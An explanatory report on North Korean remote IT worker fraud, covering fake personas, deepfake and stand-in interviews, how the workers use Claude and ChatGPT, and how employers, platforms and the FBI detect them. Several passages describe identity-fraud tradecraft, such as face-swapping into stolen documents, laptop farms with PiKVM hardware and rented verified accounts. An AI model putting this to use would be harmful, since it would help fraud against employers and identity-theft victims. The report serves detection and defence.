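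Language models have almost no role in GitLab's account of this process, which depended on image tools, a criminal document service and ordinary automation. The team's database recorded success in just over 40% of its attempts to have an identity verified. That figure does not measure how likely an employer is to catch a false applicant, because the team was trying to pass checks on professional networking sites. It also dates from September 2024, and the team did much more work on the system in the following months.

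During the project, the team copied at least 48 private code repositories it had gained access to, so some of the personas evidently won real work or trust. GitLab banned the accounts. The security company Group-IB later traced a network of false developers that extended beyond the accounts GitLab had exposed, and found that it was still active in March 2026.

Many workers alter only one photograph at a time. Microsoft found them using a face-swapping application to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished headshots for résumés. Some reused the same picture for several personas with small changes, such as a new background. GitLab reported that a North Korean in Moscow took a series of photographs of himself and used AI services to turn them into professional portraits without hiding his face.

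AI isn't essential for this work either. Another operator GitLab investigated controlled 21 personas and used ordinary photo-editing software to put his own picture into stolen American documents. AI seems to make the work faster and to supply faces that belong to nobody, so investigators can't trace them to an original photograph.

Live video is harder to fake because the software must track the worker's face and replace it many times a second, and a fast movement or a hand across the face can spoil the result. Still, the FBI warned employers in 2025 to watch for face-swapping in interviews, according to ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises*. Okta wrote that people strongly suspected of being North Korean had recently been recorded using live deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice.

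Fortune (2025) reported that CrowdStrike judged the workers "very likely" to have used live deepfakes. Its investigators had seen them search for face-swapping applications and pay premium prices for deepfake services. It added that one person could plausibly interview several times for the same job with a different face each time. The workers probably used the services they paid for, but the payments don't show how often the deepfakes fooled interviewers. Nisos's account of more than 21,000 interviews describes on-screen text, accent practice and human helpers, but no live face-swapping.

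Changing a voice may be easier than changing a face, since the software doesn't have to track movement. Microsoft observed workers using voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews. But hiding an accent doesn't make hesitant English fluent, and the sound still has to match the speaker's lips.

Deepfakes can work in fraud outside hiring. The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) reports on FaceStealer, a separate North Korean operation that used fake video calls to steal from victims. A thief only needs to fool the victim until the theft succeeds, but an applicant may face several interviewers over several weeks and then has to look like the same person at work.

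### Why teams still pay people to appear

Fraud teams still need human stand-ins, even with AI. The FBI said in October 2026 that North Korean teams increasingly relied on paid helpers, including Americans who appear on camera and foreign freelancers who attend interviews. It said the teams did this to avoid improved detection, limit the damage from police action and hold more jobs at once. Only the first reason directly concerns how hard it is to deceive an interviewer. Even with good deepfake software, a team would need more people to attend more meetings.

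According to *북, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (Hong, 2026), a Korean summary of a September 2026 NBC News report, North Korean workers had used AI filters to disguise themselves on video. Some employers responded by asking candidates to make movements that would expose a filter. The North Korean teams then seem to have turned to people from countries including Iran, Syria and Lebanon, who need no filter. Some of these stand-ins also take tests or meet company representatives in person. Pindrop, which sells tools for verifying callers, says the eleven-country alert of July 2026 also warns that stand-ins may make contact in person.

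By May 2024 the FBI already listed attending online interviews as a service that facilitators provided, so the use of stand-ins is not a new response to deepfake checks. The later reports say the practice has grown, but they don't count interviews, so the growth can't be measured from them.

Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026) contains much of the evidence for the Iranian cases. Flare, a security firm, recovered weekly reports and browser data from systems that it believes North Korean workers used. It identified at least 14 Iranian recruits by name, and at least two Iranians received formal offer letters from American employers. NBC used Flare's figures, so its report does not independently confirm them. Flare interprets "SA" in an operator's log entry about hiring in "Iran, Syria and SA" as Saudi Arabia, while Hong's summary of NBC's report gives South Africa.

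In one of Flare's examples, an operator code-named Sea controlled "Jack Long", an invented American programmer. Sea hired an Iranian developer, Hasan, and rewrote Jack Long's résumé to match Hasan's real skills. Sea then applied for more than 100 jobs a day under Jack Long's name, and Hasan took the interviews. This removed the usual gap between what the résumé claimed and what the person on camera knew. When a stand-in failed an interview, some operators watched the recording and gave advice for the next one.

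The recruits had reason to accept because sanctions on Iran kept them out of well-paid Western jobs, as the recruiters openly said in their messages. One offer letter that Flare recovered promised $500 a month for part-time interviewing and $2,700 a month after a placement. Another pitch offered $5,000 or more a month for American jobs, or $1,500 to someone who would only attend meetings while others wrote the code. At $5,000 a month, a stand-in would take slightly less than half of a $125,000 salary, the amount of one job offer in Flare's documents. An American in the Nisos cell who served as the visible employee also took about half. A convincing stand-in is therefore expensive unless the team can find one who will work for much less.

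AI may reduce the skill a stand-in needs. ChatGPT wrote the introduction for Jasmine, the untrained caller McKenzie observed, but it did not get her the meeting with a client's chief executive. McKenzie believes that an American staffing agency was a front for the cell and that its head introduced workers to clients under false identities. The technical work went to North Korean colleagues whom the client already employed as contractors.

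Not every team thinks a stand-in is the most useful person to recruit. In March 2025, the Moscow worker discussed his search for helpers with another likely North Korean. Both were willing to accept people who would only keep laptops connected, without lending an identity or joining meetings. GitLab inferred that location checks on computers gave them more trouble than identity checks did. The evidence is one conversation between two workers, about eighteen months before the FBI and NBC reports. Employers may have made video interviews harder to pass since then, or these two may have been comfortable appearing on camera themselves.

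## How much of the work does AI do once the person is hired?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of a North Korean worker's job AI does. The closest substitute is Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which breaks down what some of the workers asked Claude, the company's language model, to do. Anthropic concluded that these workers depended completely on AI and did not appear able to write code, fix errors or write a professional message without it. The governments that issued the July 2026 alert, by contrast, say North Korean IT workers are often highly skilled.

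### What the workers asked Claude to do

Anthropic banned "a large number of accounts" that it had found through public reporting and information from partners. It judged that about 80% of their use was "consistent with active employment". It also sorted their activity into four categories. Front-end development (building the parts of a website or app that users see) made up 61%, general programming and scripting 26%, interview preparation 10%, and back-end work on servers 3%.

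These percentages describe what people asked Claude, so the 80% figure does not mean that AI did 80% of their work for employers. Someone who wrote most of a program alone and asked Claude only about its web page would appear in the data as a front-end developer. The large gap between front-end and back-end use could mean that the workers mostly held front-end jobs, that they wrote server code without help, or that Anthropic counted much of their back-end use as general programming.

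The 80% figure also depends on a judgement about what the requests were for. A request to fix a web page looks much the same whether the page belongs to an employer, a freelance client or a portfolio of invented projects. The three coding categories add up to 90%, so if both figures describe the same activity, at least a tenth of it was coding for something other than a current job, perhaps test assignments for job applications. None of the four categories covers emails or chat messages, although Anthropic says the workers relied on Claude for both. Anthropic did not explain how it sorted the requests, how many accounts it counted or over what period.

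Anthropic illustrated the questions with simulated prompts. Several are elementary: how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, how to use Outlook, and what a line of text for connecting to a database means. In others, the user asks Claude to revise some code, explain the code for a settings page, or say how to set up a project. One is about a task few employers would give to a beginner, running Kafka (which passes data between programs) on Kubernetes (which manages software across many servers).

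Some of the questions are about language and office culture. One is about the meaning of "^_^", and another is about a colleague's message that mentioned the season's first picnic and ended with a smiling emoji. In a third, the user wants advice on answering a client who has asked for an hourly rate and a summary of the user's experience. The examples show the range of help the workers wanted, but not how often they asked each kind of question or whether the same person asked about both databases and office culture.

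### Could skilled workers leave the same record?

Anthropic's wording varies in confidence. In some places it writes that the workers "appear unable" to do basic technical tasks, and elsewhere that they "cannot" build basic front-end components without step-by-step guidance. In its web summary, Anthropic goes further and says that AI "has eliminated" the limit that years of specialised training once placed on the scheme. It also says there that the scheme began before language models came into wide use, so at least some of the earlier workers must have been able to program without them.

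According to the FBI's copy of the July 2026 alert, North Korean IT workers "often possess high-level skills" and seek work developing websites, mobile apps and blockchain software. Some also make money from fraudulent currency trading with automated systems they built. Chollima Group, a website about these workers, says one freelance platform told UN experts it believed most of the skilled cryptocurrency developers online were North Korean. This second-hand claim is almost certainly exaggerated, but the platform is unlikely to have made it if these workers couldn't code.

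A skilled programmer can still ask an AI elementary questions. Workers under pressure to meet a monthly quota may take any job they can get, and an expert in blockchain software may know little about web pages. Microsoft found that AI helped workers meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains". The worker's AI account would contain every question about the unfamiliar part of the job but none of the code the worker wrote unaided.

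The split between callers and developers in McKenzie's cell suggests another explanation. A caller might ask what a database connection is to follow a client meeting, without having to build one. A developer with poor English might ask for help with every email but write good software. If an analyst pooled both groups' accounts, the typical user would seem unable to program or communicate, even if nobody in the cell lacked both skills.

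The cell also provides evidence that some developers lack experience with particular products. McKenzie found that two members billed a client's customers for work involving Auth0, a service that handles logins, while one of them told colleagues he had no experience with it. Many honest developers also learn products on the job, though they would normally have to tell their manager.

Subcontracting could produce the same record in two ways. The FBI describes freelancers in South Asia and West Africa, and if an inexperienced one used the persona's AI account, an analyst would mistake the freelancer's lack of skill for the North Korean's. Or the North Korean might receive finished code from a freelancer and ask Claude to explain it before a meeting. Group-IB also found packages of persona materials that operators may have handed to one another, and an operator who took over a job halfway through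 would have good reason to ask how to set up the project.

Subcontracting may explain some of the accounts, but probably not all of them. A man named Raney, whose identity one team wanted to use to get past background checks, told Fortune (2025) that the team's own workers "handle essentially all the work".

Anthropic's sample may also have made dependence look more common than it is. It contained only accounts the company had found, starting with operations someone had already exposed. Careless or inexperienced workers are probably easier to expose. The percentages also count activity rather than people, so a good programmer who asked Claude one question a week would barely affect them. Workers who used only ChatGPT, or no AI at all, would not appear in the sample.

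Most surprisingly, Anthropic concluded that people who couldn't program were keeping jobs at Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue. The full report cites "public reporting" for the claim that they worked at these companies, but the web summary omits this attribution. Fortune, for example, had reported in April 2025 that North Korea had sent thousands of workers to China and Russia to get jobs at hundreds of such companies, but it called them trained software developers. Public reporting can show that North Koreans worked for large companies, but not that the people asking how to use Outlook were among them.

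Anthropic's published evidence supports the conclusion that some people in the scheme relied heavily on Claude for routine technical work and for English. It doesn't establish that the same people struggled with simple tasks for months, though Anthropic may have seen this in the conversations, which outsiders can't read.

### Watching three workers on the job

*Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* (Eldritch and García, 2026), published a year later, independently supports that narrower conclusion. It describes how Eldritch and García posed as the staff of a cryptocurrency start-up, hired three suspected North Korean workers, and gave them remote desktops that recorded what they did. ANY.RUN, a security company, supplied the desktops and published the account.

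The investigators say the workers relied heavily on ChatGPT for "mundane questions" and used it to complete assignments instead of asking their employer for help. The workers also searched online for what the investigators considered basics, such as how to build updatable smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). They had trouble getting the free test currency that developers use, and once pasted a website address into a wallet address field. One complained to ChatGPT that every source now charged real money. They then carried on with imaginary assets. The front-end developer produced a page that looked AI-generated and much like many others.

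This is direct evidence of dependence on AI, since the investigators saw the screens as well as the questions. But it comes from only three people, who reached the company through one recruiter and then through one another. A start-up that barely checked its staff may not have attracted the best workers. The investigators also caused some of the slow progress themselves by cutting the network and making the mouse cursor disappear.

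The investigators found these three workers' code faulty and their lack of skill obvious, even though the three had ChatGPT and an AI code editor. The case also weakens Anthropic's claim that workers who depended on AI were delivering work that satisfied their employers.

### More jobs, less training or better English

Investigators disagree about what AI changes for a worker who already has a job. Some say it lets each worker hold more jobs. Anthropic thought each operator could now "likely" hold several jobs at once that they could not have held without AI. Okta also said the workers used AI to help maintain several roles, although it could see only which services they visited. According to Fortune, CrowdStrike credited most of the workers' success to automating the process of getting and keeping jobs. Tom's Hardware quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the workers, once hired, used code assistants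 and translation tools for daily tasks.

None of these companies published a count of jobs per worker before and after AI. CrowdStrike's rising count of cases could reflect more workers rather than more jobs per worker. Recorded Future found that each operator maintained several personas, but this is a poor substitute for a count of jobs because a persona may be unemployed or hold more than one position. Court records in the Chapman case show four or five employers for each stolen identity, but not how many people shared an identity or how many of those jobs were held at the same time.

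The number of workers is uncertain too. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 of them were in China, but nobody has counted the jobs they hold. Some workers were already earning more than $300,000 a year in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so high earnings today don't prove that AI has multiplied the number of jobs a worker can hold.

The FBI instead credits paid helpers with letting workers hold more jobs. A coding assistant shortens each task, but it can't easily fill in for a worker who has two video meetings at once, as a hired stand-in can. AI may therefore help most in jobs with few meetings.

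Another claim is that AI reduces the training a worker needs. North Korea traditionally sent its IT workers through years of study at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, and Anthropic argued that this training had limited how many workers the state could deploy. If AI removed that limit, the state could send people with much less schooling. Jasmine, the untrained caller in McKenzie's cell, shows that a team can use someone who can't code, but her case doesn't show that such a person can do a developer's job with AI.

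The evidence that AI helps with English is stronger. Microsoft found that workers used AI to translate messages, write professional replies and keep a consistent tone across email and chat. Jack, the front-end developer at the fake start-up, seemed to depend on a live translation tool during meetings. At one daily meeting he began to panic as his turn to speak approached, and the investigators concluded that the tool had probably failed. Language help could be valuable even to an excellent programmer, because an employer may fire someone who writes good code but can't discuss it.

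It is also possible that the workers use AI just as other developers do. Microsoft says that many employees make requests such as "help me respond to this email", and that these workers differ in that they intend to make a false identity believable. If the workers do use AI like other developers, it may make them more productive without giving them any advantage over honest colleagues. Still, an honest new employee who doesn't understand a task can ask a colleague, while someone pretending to have ten years of experience may prefer to ask a chatbot.

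These claims can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More jobs per worker | Pay and chat records showing the same people holding more jobs at once after they adopted AI, with no extra helpers | The number of jobs rises only when a team hires more helpers |
| Less training | Recruits with little technical schooling keep developer jobs and do the work themselves | New developers have as much training as earlier ones |
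| Better English | Workers with weak English keep jobs longer once they have AI, while fluent colleagues see little change | Both groups improve equally |
| An ordinary developer's tool | The workers ask much the same questions as honest developers in similar jobs | The workers ask far more elementary questions about the same kinds of task |

The comparison in the last row would be the easiest for Anthropic to make, because it has both kinds of account. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether 61% front-end work is unusual or whether many honest developers also ask what a database connection string means. Anthropic's bans could have provided another test. If the workers couldn't function without AI, the quality of their work should have dropped when they lost their accounts, unless they quickly moved to another provider. Anthropic did not report what happened to their jobs.

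### Why finished code is weaker evidence of skill

An employer could once learn a good deal about a programmer from whether their software worked. This is less reliable now that coding agents, a type of AI system, can read a project's files, edit them, run the program and correct errors without a person writing each line. The person still sets the task but may understand little of the result.

North Korean groups have already used AI agents for work that resembles ordinary IT jobs. In March 2026 Microsoft reported that Coral Sleet, a group it links to the remote workers, had used agents to create fake company websites, set up remote servers and test software. Coral Sleet did this to lure victims, but a legitimate employer might pay a developer for the same skills. Microsoft said at the time that it had not seen attackers use agents on a large scale, and that reliability was one of the limits.

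Adoption later in the year was high but uneven. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) found "varying levels of adoption" among the groups. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) reports that Microsoft placed Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet (its name for a group of IT workers) at the highest of four stages, which means they used AI throughout their work. Microsoft still judged that people directed the operations. The ranking describes how widely a group uses AI, so it doesn't show how much of a worker's code an agent writes.

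In an experiment by Anthropic, participants completed a programming task with a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them, some with AI help and some without. ITPro reports that the AI users were not significantly faster. On a test of what they had learned, the AI users scored from below 45% to just under 60%, lower than those who had worked without AI. The participants weren't fraudsters, but a manager who saw only the completed tasks could easily have missed this difference in understanding.

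Signs that AI wrote a piece of code don't show whether the employee could have written it alone. Microsoft found emojis used as status markers and conversational comments in malicious software, and it recommends that defenders look for overlong names and needlessly complicated structure. In an ordinary company, these signs would also appear in the work of honest developers who use AI coding tools. An expert may let an agent write routine code to save time, while a novice may do so because they can't write it themselves.

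Asking the developer to explain the code, or to change it while someone watches, tests understanding more directly. But a worker who reads chatbot answers during a job interview can do the same in a meeting about the code, and a skilled North Korean programmer would pass without help.

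## What can employers and hiring platforms see?

Working code and fluent messages no longer reveal much about who produced them, so employers have to check identity instead. A persona often combines one person's name with another's face, a facilitator's address and somebody else's bank account. Most signals of fraud are mismatches between these parts.

The table lists the main signals in the order an employer would encounter them. Each signal can have an innocent explanation, and facilitators or teammates can weaken any of the signals.

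| Stage | Signal | Why it arises | Honest explanation | How helpers weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before interview | Documents, phone number or email shared with other applicants | Teams reuse material across personas | Common résumé templates, a family phone | A facilitator supplies genuine documents and contact details |
| Before interview | New, thin or recently changed profile | The team has just built the persona or replaced a banned account | A private person, a new graduate, a career change | A facilitator rents out an account with years of real activity |
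| Before interview | Jobs nobody can confirm | The team invented them | The company closed or won't discuss former staff | Teammates pose as referees |
| Interview | Face doesn't match the ID, or the video looks altered | The worker is using someone else's identity | An old photo, a poor camera, a background filter | A facilitator appears with their own face and ID |
| Interview | Delayed or read-out answers | The worker is waiting for a chatbot or a colleague | Nerves, a second language, a slow connection | A fluent stand-in answers |
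| Interview and later | A different person turns up | One person interviews and another works | New glasses or hair, bad lighting | The same stand-in attends every meeting |
| Onboarding | Changed delivery address | The laptop has to reach a laptop farm | A recent move, a stay with relatives | The application gives the facilitator's address from the start |
| Onboarding | Bank account in another name | The worker can't open one as the persona | A married name, a shared account | The owner of the identity opens the account |
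| Employment | Remote-control software or hardware | The worker is in another country | Technical support, a second computer | A facilitator attaches hardware that needs no installed software |
| Employment | Impossible location | The worker's real connection shows | Travel, a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) | The laptop stays on a home connection in the right country |
| Employment | Several people on one account | A team shares the job | Help from a colleague | One person handles all the calls |

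### Before the interview

Employers can most easily notice reused material by comparing applicants with one another. Fortune (2025) advises looking for recycled phrasing and overlapping career timelines, which suggest that a team has filled in a template. *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025) describes a company that hired the same North Korean man three times, believing he was three people. He had used the same photograph under three names, with small changes such as hair length.

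A referral from a current employee doesn't rule out fraud. Roger Grimes of KnowBe4 told Gerut that some workers perform very well, then use their good reputation to recommend friends, or themselves under another identity.

Searching the web for an applicant's photograph has become less useful. Flare and IBM X-Force found workers using AI to edit pictures of other people so that an image search wouldn't find the originals. The workers did the same with pictures of rooms, which they used as video backgrounds.

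The same investigators examined the workers' profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Some profiles held empty projects with generic names and were padded with copies of other people's work. Others were empty because the worker used them only for an employer's private code. Many honest programmers also have bare profiles, since companies rarely let them publish what they write at work. An employer can therefore learn more from reading the code than from checking whether a profile exists, but can learn very little from an empty profile.

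Work histories are harder to fake if the employer checks them independently. KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* (2025) relays the FBI's advice to contact former employers and schools directly. Flare and IBM X-Force found that workers looked up how real companies format their email addresses, then wrote reference letters that seemed to come from those companies. An employer who replies to the address on such a letter may reach the applicant's own team.

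Even in a direct call, the company will confirm the employment if the team has borrowed the identity of someone who really worked there.

### At the interview

Harrison Leggio, a start-up founder, told Fortune (2025) that many of the suspicious candidates he kept meeting said they couldn't turn on their cameras. When they did, the daylight was wrong for the place they claimed to be in, and he could hear other interviews going on in the same room. They also struggled to describe the past work listed in their profiles.

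The last of these is probably the most useful, because it concerns the job. Honest candidates also turn their cameras off, and a noisy room could be a shared office. Leggio also mentioned Korean accents, but an accent is not evidence of fraud, because millions of people with Korean accents are free to work where they like. Interviewers can also miss real warning signs. Grimes said that when a candidate who claims to come from Texas knows nothing about the state, recruiters sometimes attribute this to cultural differences.

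The July 2026 alert on the FBI's website lists several warning signs for employers: a face that doesn't match the photo ID, a manipulated picture, a contact who changes with the time of day, refusing video calls, asking for cryptocurrency, and offering to work below the market rate. It also includes an older sign, clumsy machine translation in a profile, but notes that language models can now make the text convincing. Employers who relied on bad English would mostly catch honest foreign applicants and the least careful fraud teams.

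### Can people or software recognise a false face?

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies that measured how well people identify realistic fake faces. In many of them, untrained participants were about as accurate as random guessing. A recruiter is therefore unlikely to spot a synthetic profile picture by eye.

Video gives viewers more clues than still images do. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants judged recorded videos, half of them deepfakes, and were right 76% of the time. They missed 108 of 390 deepfakes and called 82 of 390 real videos fake. They were just as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, so an interviewer's confidence is a poor guide. The participants only had to look for fakes, whereas an interviewer also has to run the interview. However, an interviewer can ask the person to move.

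In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking people to perform actions on live video helps software detect a face swap. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, appearing as themselves in 36 and using one of two publicly available face-swapping programs in 72. The system prompted them to hold still for two seconds, then to perform five to nine actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face. It checked that they had done each action and searched the video for traces of a swap.

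The system missed two of the 72 swaps and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Movement clearly improved detection. The chance that the detector would score a randomly chosen swap as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session (50% if guessing) rose from about 88% while people held still to about 99% over the whole set of actions.

Some actions were much less useful than others. Smiling and other facial expressions didn't clearly improve detection. Covering the face with a hand made one of the two programs harder to detect than when the person held still. That program had a feature that left a hand in front of the face unaltered, which probably explains the result, though the researchers didn't repeat the test with the feature off. An interviewer who asks for a hand in front of the face may therefore be falsely reassured. Turning the head looked more promising, but the test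 included only six people, too few to rank the actions.

People using a swap also took longer to get the system to accept each action, typically 3.6 or 4.0 seconds against 3.1 for genuine users. Software can measure that gap, but an interviewer would hardly notice it. The volunteers came from one broad ethnic group and sat in good light, and the researchers left out sessions that timed out, so the error rates in ordinary job interviews could be quite different.

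The US Department of Homeland Security has run larger tests of commercial products, including some that perform liveness checks, which try to establish that a real person is in front of the camera. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on 18 of these liveness products. Three of the six that asked the user to do something met the department's minimum standard for catching fakes, but only one of the twelve that just analysed the picture did.

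The tests of these products used "presentation attacks", in which someone shows the camera a false face, such as a mask or a photograph. Firc and colleagues note that the international standard for testing presentation attacks doesn't cover a different method, feeding altered video straight into a call. They also cite earlier research in which such video got past commercial liveness checks. An employer buying one of these products should ask which kind of attack the seller has tested.

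| Who or what did the checking | Fakes accepted | Genuine people or documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People watching recorded videos | 28% | 21% |
| Firc and colleagues' system, live face swaps | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| Paravision's liveness check, no action required | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| Idemia's liveness check, user performs an action | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| ID document checker that rejected the fewest genuine documents | 13.8% | 0.6% |
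| ID document checker that rejected the most | Above 10% | Above 97% |

The rows come from different tests with different fakes, so they don't form a ranking. The two liveness products were also among the best of the 18.

### Checking documents and meeting in person

The last two rows of the table come from the same Homeland Security programme. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a test of seven ID validation products on genuine documents from Maryland and California and forgeries from a government laboratory. Five products accepted too many forgeries to meet the minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents.

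Software was better at matching a selfie to the photograph on an ID. Ten of 16 products met all the minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports 1,632 volunteers, so this is much stronger evidence than the six-person experiment.

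Matching a selfie to an identity document doesn't help if the forger has put the worker's own face on the document. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes a sales and marketing employee whose identity documents had valid numbers but an altered photograph. Huntress, a security firm that monitors its customers' computers, found an arrest photograph online of a man with the same full name, date of birth and state, but a different face. The signature also seemed to be a digital overlay. Selfie matching would probably have passed this employee, because the photograph on the documents showed the same person who would appear on camera.

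The FBI suggests that employers use E-Verify, the US government's system for checking whether someone may work in the country, or ask for a passport or several forms of identification. It says only that these steps "raise friction" for the workers. US law also limits which documents an employer may demand.

Meeting in person defeats face-swapping software, and Flare's *North Korean IT Worker Employment Fraud* (2026) recommends doing interviews, laptop collection or part of onboarding face to face where possible. Nobody seems to have published a test of how many false applicants in-person meetings catch. The July 2026 alert says platforms should consider requiring in-person interviews, but also warns that stand-ins now meet clients in person. A meeting shows that a real person with that face will turn up, but not that the same person will do the work.

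Repeated meetings would be harder for a team to keep up, because the stand-in would have to keep coming. Flare and IBM X-Force recovered a message in which a worker seemed to encourage delaying face-to-face meetings for as long as possible before quitting. A firm request to meet might have ended that worker's job, though perhaps after several salary payments.

### Asking for an insult to Kim Jong Un

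A simpler test, asking candidates to disparage Kim Jong Un, has become popular among recruiters. According to Gizmodo's *Undercover North Korean Remote Workers Hate This One Weird Question*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike recommended asking candidates how fat Kim is, because North Korean workers balk at the question. Leggio made applicants insult Kim before he would interview them. The reasoning is that a North Korean would be too loyal, or too frightened, to comply.

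The evidence is anecdotal. In an April 2026 video described by NDTV, a candidate with a Japanese name fell silent when the interviewer asked for an insult, and the connection dropped. The person who posted the video said the trick "won't work forever". A researcher known as SttyK had already told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that it no longer worked because the workers had noticed it. Hyun-Seung Lee, a defector who knew some earlier IT workers, told Gerut that it might still expose some of them, since he still reacts emotionally to such insults.

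No one has published how many candidates have been asked the question about Kim Jong Un, how many refused to answer, or how many of those were North Korean. An honest applicant might also hang up, thinking the interview is a joke or a scam. A candidate who readily insults Kim may be an American or Iranian stand-in with no reason to refuse. The question could occasionally catch a careless North Korean worker, but employers should not treat passing it as evidence that a candidate is genuine.

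### After the laptop arrives

Once the company sends out a laptop, it can collect evidence that doesn't depend on interview performance. Huntress identified five likely North Korean workers at its customers in 2026, and one of those investigations shows how much a single laptop can record.

In August an outside security firm told a financial services company that a new employee might be North Korean. Huntress examined the employee's laptop and reconstructed its movements. Someone first used the employee's account on 27 July, probably when the laptop arrived. Four days later the laptop connected to a travel router for about twelve hours, which suggested that someone was moving it again. It then joined a home wireless network, and within five hours someone had attached a PiKVM, the kind of remote-control hardware that Nisos found at its applicant's laptop farm. The laptop switched to a wired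 connection and never used wireless again.

The user tested the sound and microphone online. A few days later, someone connected a device that can feed outside video into a call as if it came from a webcam. The employee had also downloaded a portrait, which was a real programmer's GitHub photograph with an altered face. When Huntress reported back, the company confirmed that the employee had refused to show the room and avoided appearing on camera.

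Almost every item has an innocent use. Technicians control machines remotely, people who stream video own the capture device, and anyone might test a microphone before a meeting. Huntress says the capture device proves nothing on its own and mattered because it appeared with the PiKVM. Huntress then searched its other customers' computers for the two devices and found the sales and marketing employee with the altered documents, who had started 13 days earlier. A security firm with many customers can therefore make some comparisons that a single employer can't.

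An Australian healthcare organisation already suspected three employees when it called Huntress in February. They worked under Chinese identities and often logged in through Astrill, a VPN that investigators have linked to the scheme. Two of them had stored identity documents that looked plausible separately, but the passports had issue dates one day apart, and the two people supposedly lived on the same street. The passport photographs had been taken eight minutes apart on the same model of phone, and both electricity bills contained the same odd spelling mistakes. Both employees had apparently submitted the back of the same identity card.

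Their working hours were less revealing because activity peaked at midnight Universal Time, which is nine in the morning in North Korea but also falls within the working day in Australia and China.

Investigators disagree about how much a connection through the VPN service Astrill proves. Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip* reports that the security company LevelBlue calls such a connection a "high-fidelity indicator" of North Korean activity. Huntress treats VPN use as supporting evidence that produces false positives. Huntress' view seems safer, because Astrill is popular in China, where people have ordinary reasons to want a VPN. In LevelBlue's case, a change of location triggered the alarm. The worker normally logged in from China, and monitoring software flagged an attempt from an unfamiliar device in Missouri.

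A match with a known laptop farm is stronger evidence. Korea Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms* describes an AI start-up that received an alert the day after a new employee began work. The employee's IP address belonged to a laptop farm in New Mexico with links to North Korea, and the company dismissed the worker that day. The real owner of the identity, a man in Texas, then confirmed the fraud when he called to ask why he had received a welcome package.

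Workers change their methods in response to what employers look for. The *i³ Threat Advisory* from DTEX, a security firm, reports that some have used their access at one company to get into another. DTEX believes this is a deliberate move away from the remote-control tools that employers now recognise. Some also use a separate laptop to access the employer's laptop, according to the FBI's October notice.

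Job performance is a weak signal in either direction. Flare and IBM X-Force found that many placements ended after weeks or months, when managers questioned the work or colleagues had to explain basic tasks. But Nisos, discussing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, warns that some of these workers are top performers. An employer who investigates only poor performers would miss them.

### What only a platform can see

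The July 2026 alert lists warning signs for platforms, including accounts that share an identity document or IP address, and one account that connects from several IP addresses within a short time. It also lists frequent changes of name, contact details or bank account, a payment account in someone else's name, forged documents, very long sessions, implausibly high working hours and reviews that users write about themselves. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, published separate warning signs for employers and platforms in 2022.

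These patterns arise because one operator runs many accounts, several people take shifts on one account, and bans force the team to keep replacing names and bank details. Flare and IBM X-Force found workers bidding on 80 to 1,000 freelance projects a month and winning about ten. *Fake North Korean IT workers are rampant* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the 22 personas Recorded Future studied together applied for up to 60 jobs a day, though each employer would have seen only one ordinary application.

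Honest users can produce many of the same patterns. Housemates and students share IP addresses, a traveller with a VPN may seem to log in from several countries, and a small agency may let several employees use one account, even if the platform forbids it. Reuse of one identity document is harder to explain, so it deserves more weight than a shared connection.

Facilitators weaken this evidence by selling or renting accounts that have already passed the platform's checks. Such an account has a genuine document, a genuine owner and sometimes years of normal activity. A later check can still disrupt the arrangement because the owner has to return to pass it. Flare and IBM X-Force found messages in which a worker and an account broker argued over this problem on the freelance site Upwork. Unannounced repeat checks may therefore work better than a stricter check at registration, though no platform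 has published figures that would show whether they do.

Platforms also miss a great deal. Workers open accounts on many sites at once, and each site sees only the accounts opened there. Some workers bypass platforms by applying through a company's own website. For full-time jobs, normally only the employer sees the delivery address, the payroll account, the laptop and the daily meetings.

### The FBI's "identity in depth"

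In a notice of 13 October 2026, the FBI told companies that no single indicator can reliably identify these workers. It recommended "identity in depth", in which companies keep verifying identity throughout employment and combine what they learn at each stage. The name is modelled on the security practice of using several layers of defence so that one failure doesn't let an intruder in.

Several weak signals together justify a closer look at a person, and the FBI wants "substantive review" of such cases because of the risk to honest staff. Suppose a new employee changes the delivery address, connects through a VPN and keeps the camera off. Each fact is unremarkable alone, but together they would justify an unscheduled video call and a check of what is plugged into the laptop, though not dismissal. How strongly several signals point to fraud depends on how rare fraud is and whether one innocent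 cause could explain them all.

The FBI contrasts this with fixed rules, which workers can learn and get around. It warns against relying on lists of banned names, which are unreliable and can block qualified applicants.

The approach also requires departments to talk to each other. Human resources holds the identity documents, the IT department can examine the laptop, and the manager knows who avoids the camera. At the financial services company that Huntress helped, those facts were combined only after an outsider raised the alarm. Unit 42, the consulting arm of Palo Alto Networks, also considers no single control sufficient and recommends using several layers of them, according to Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026).

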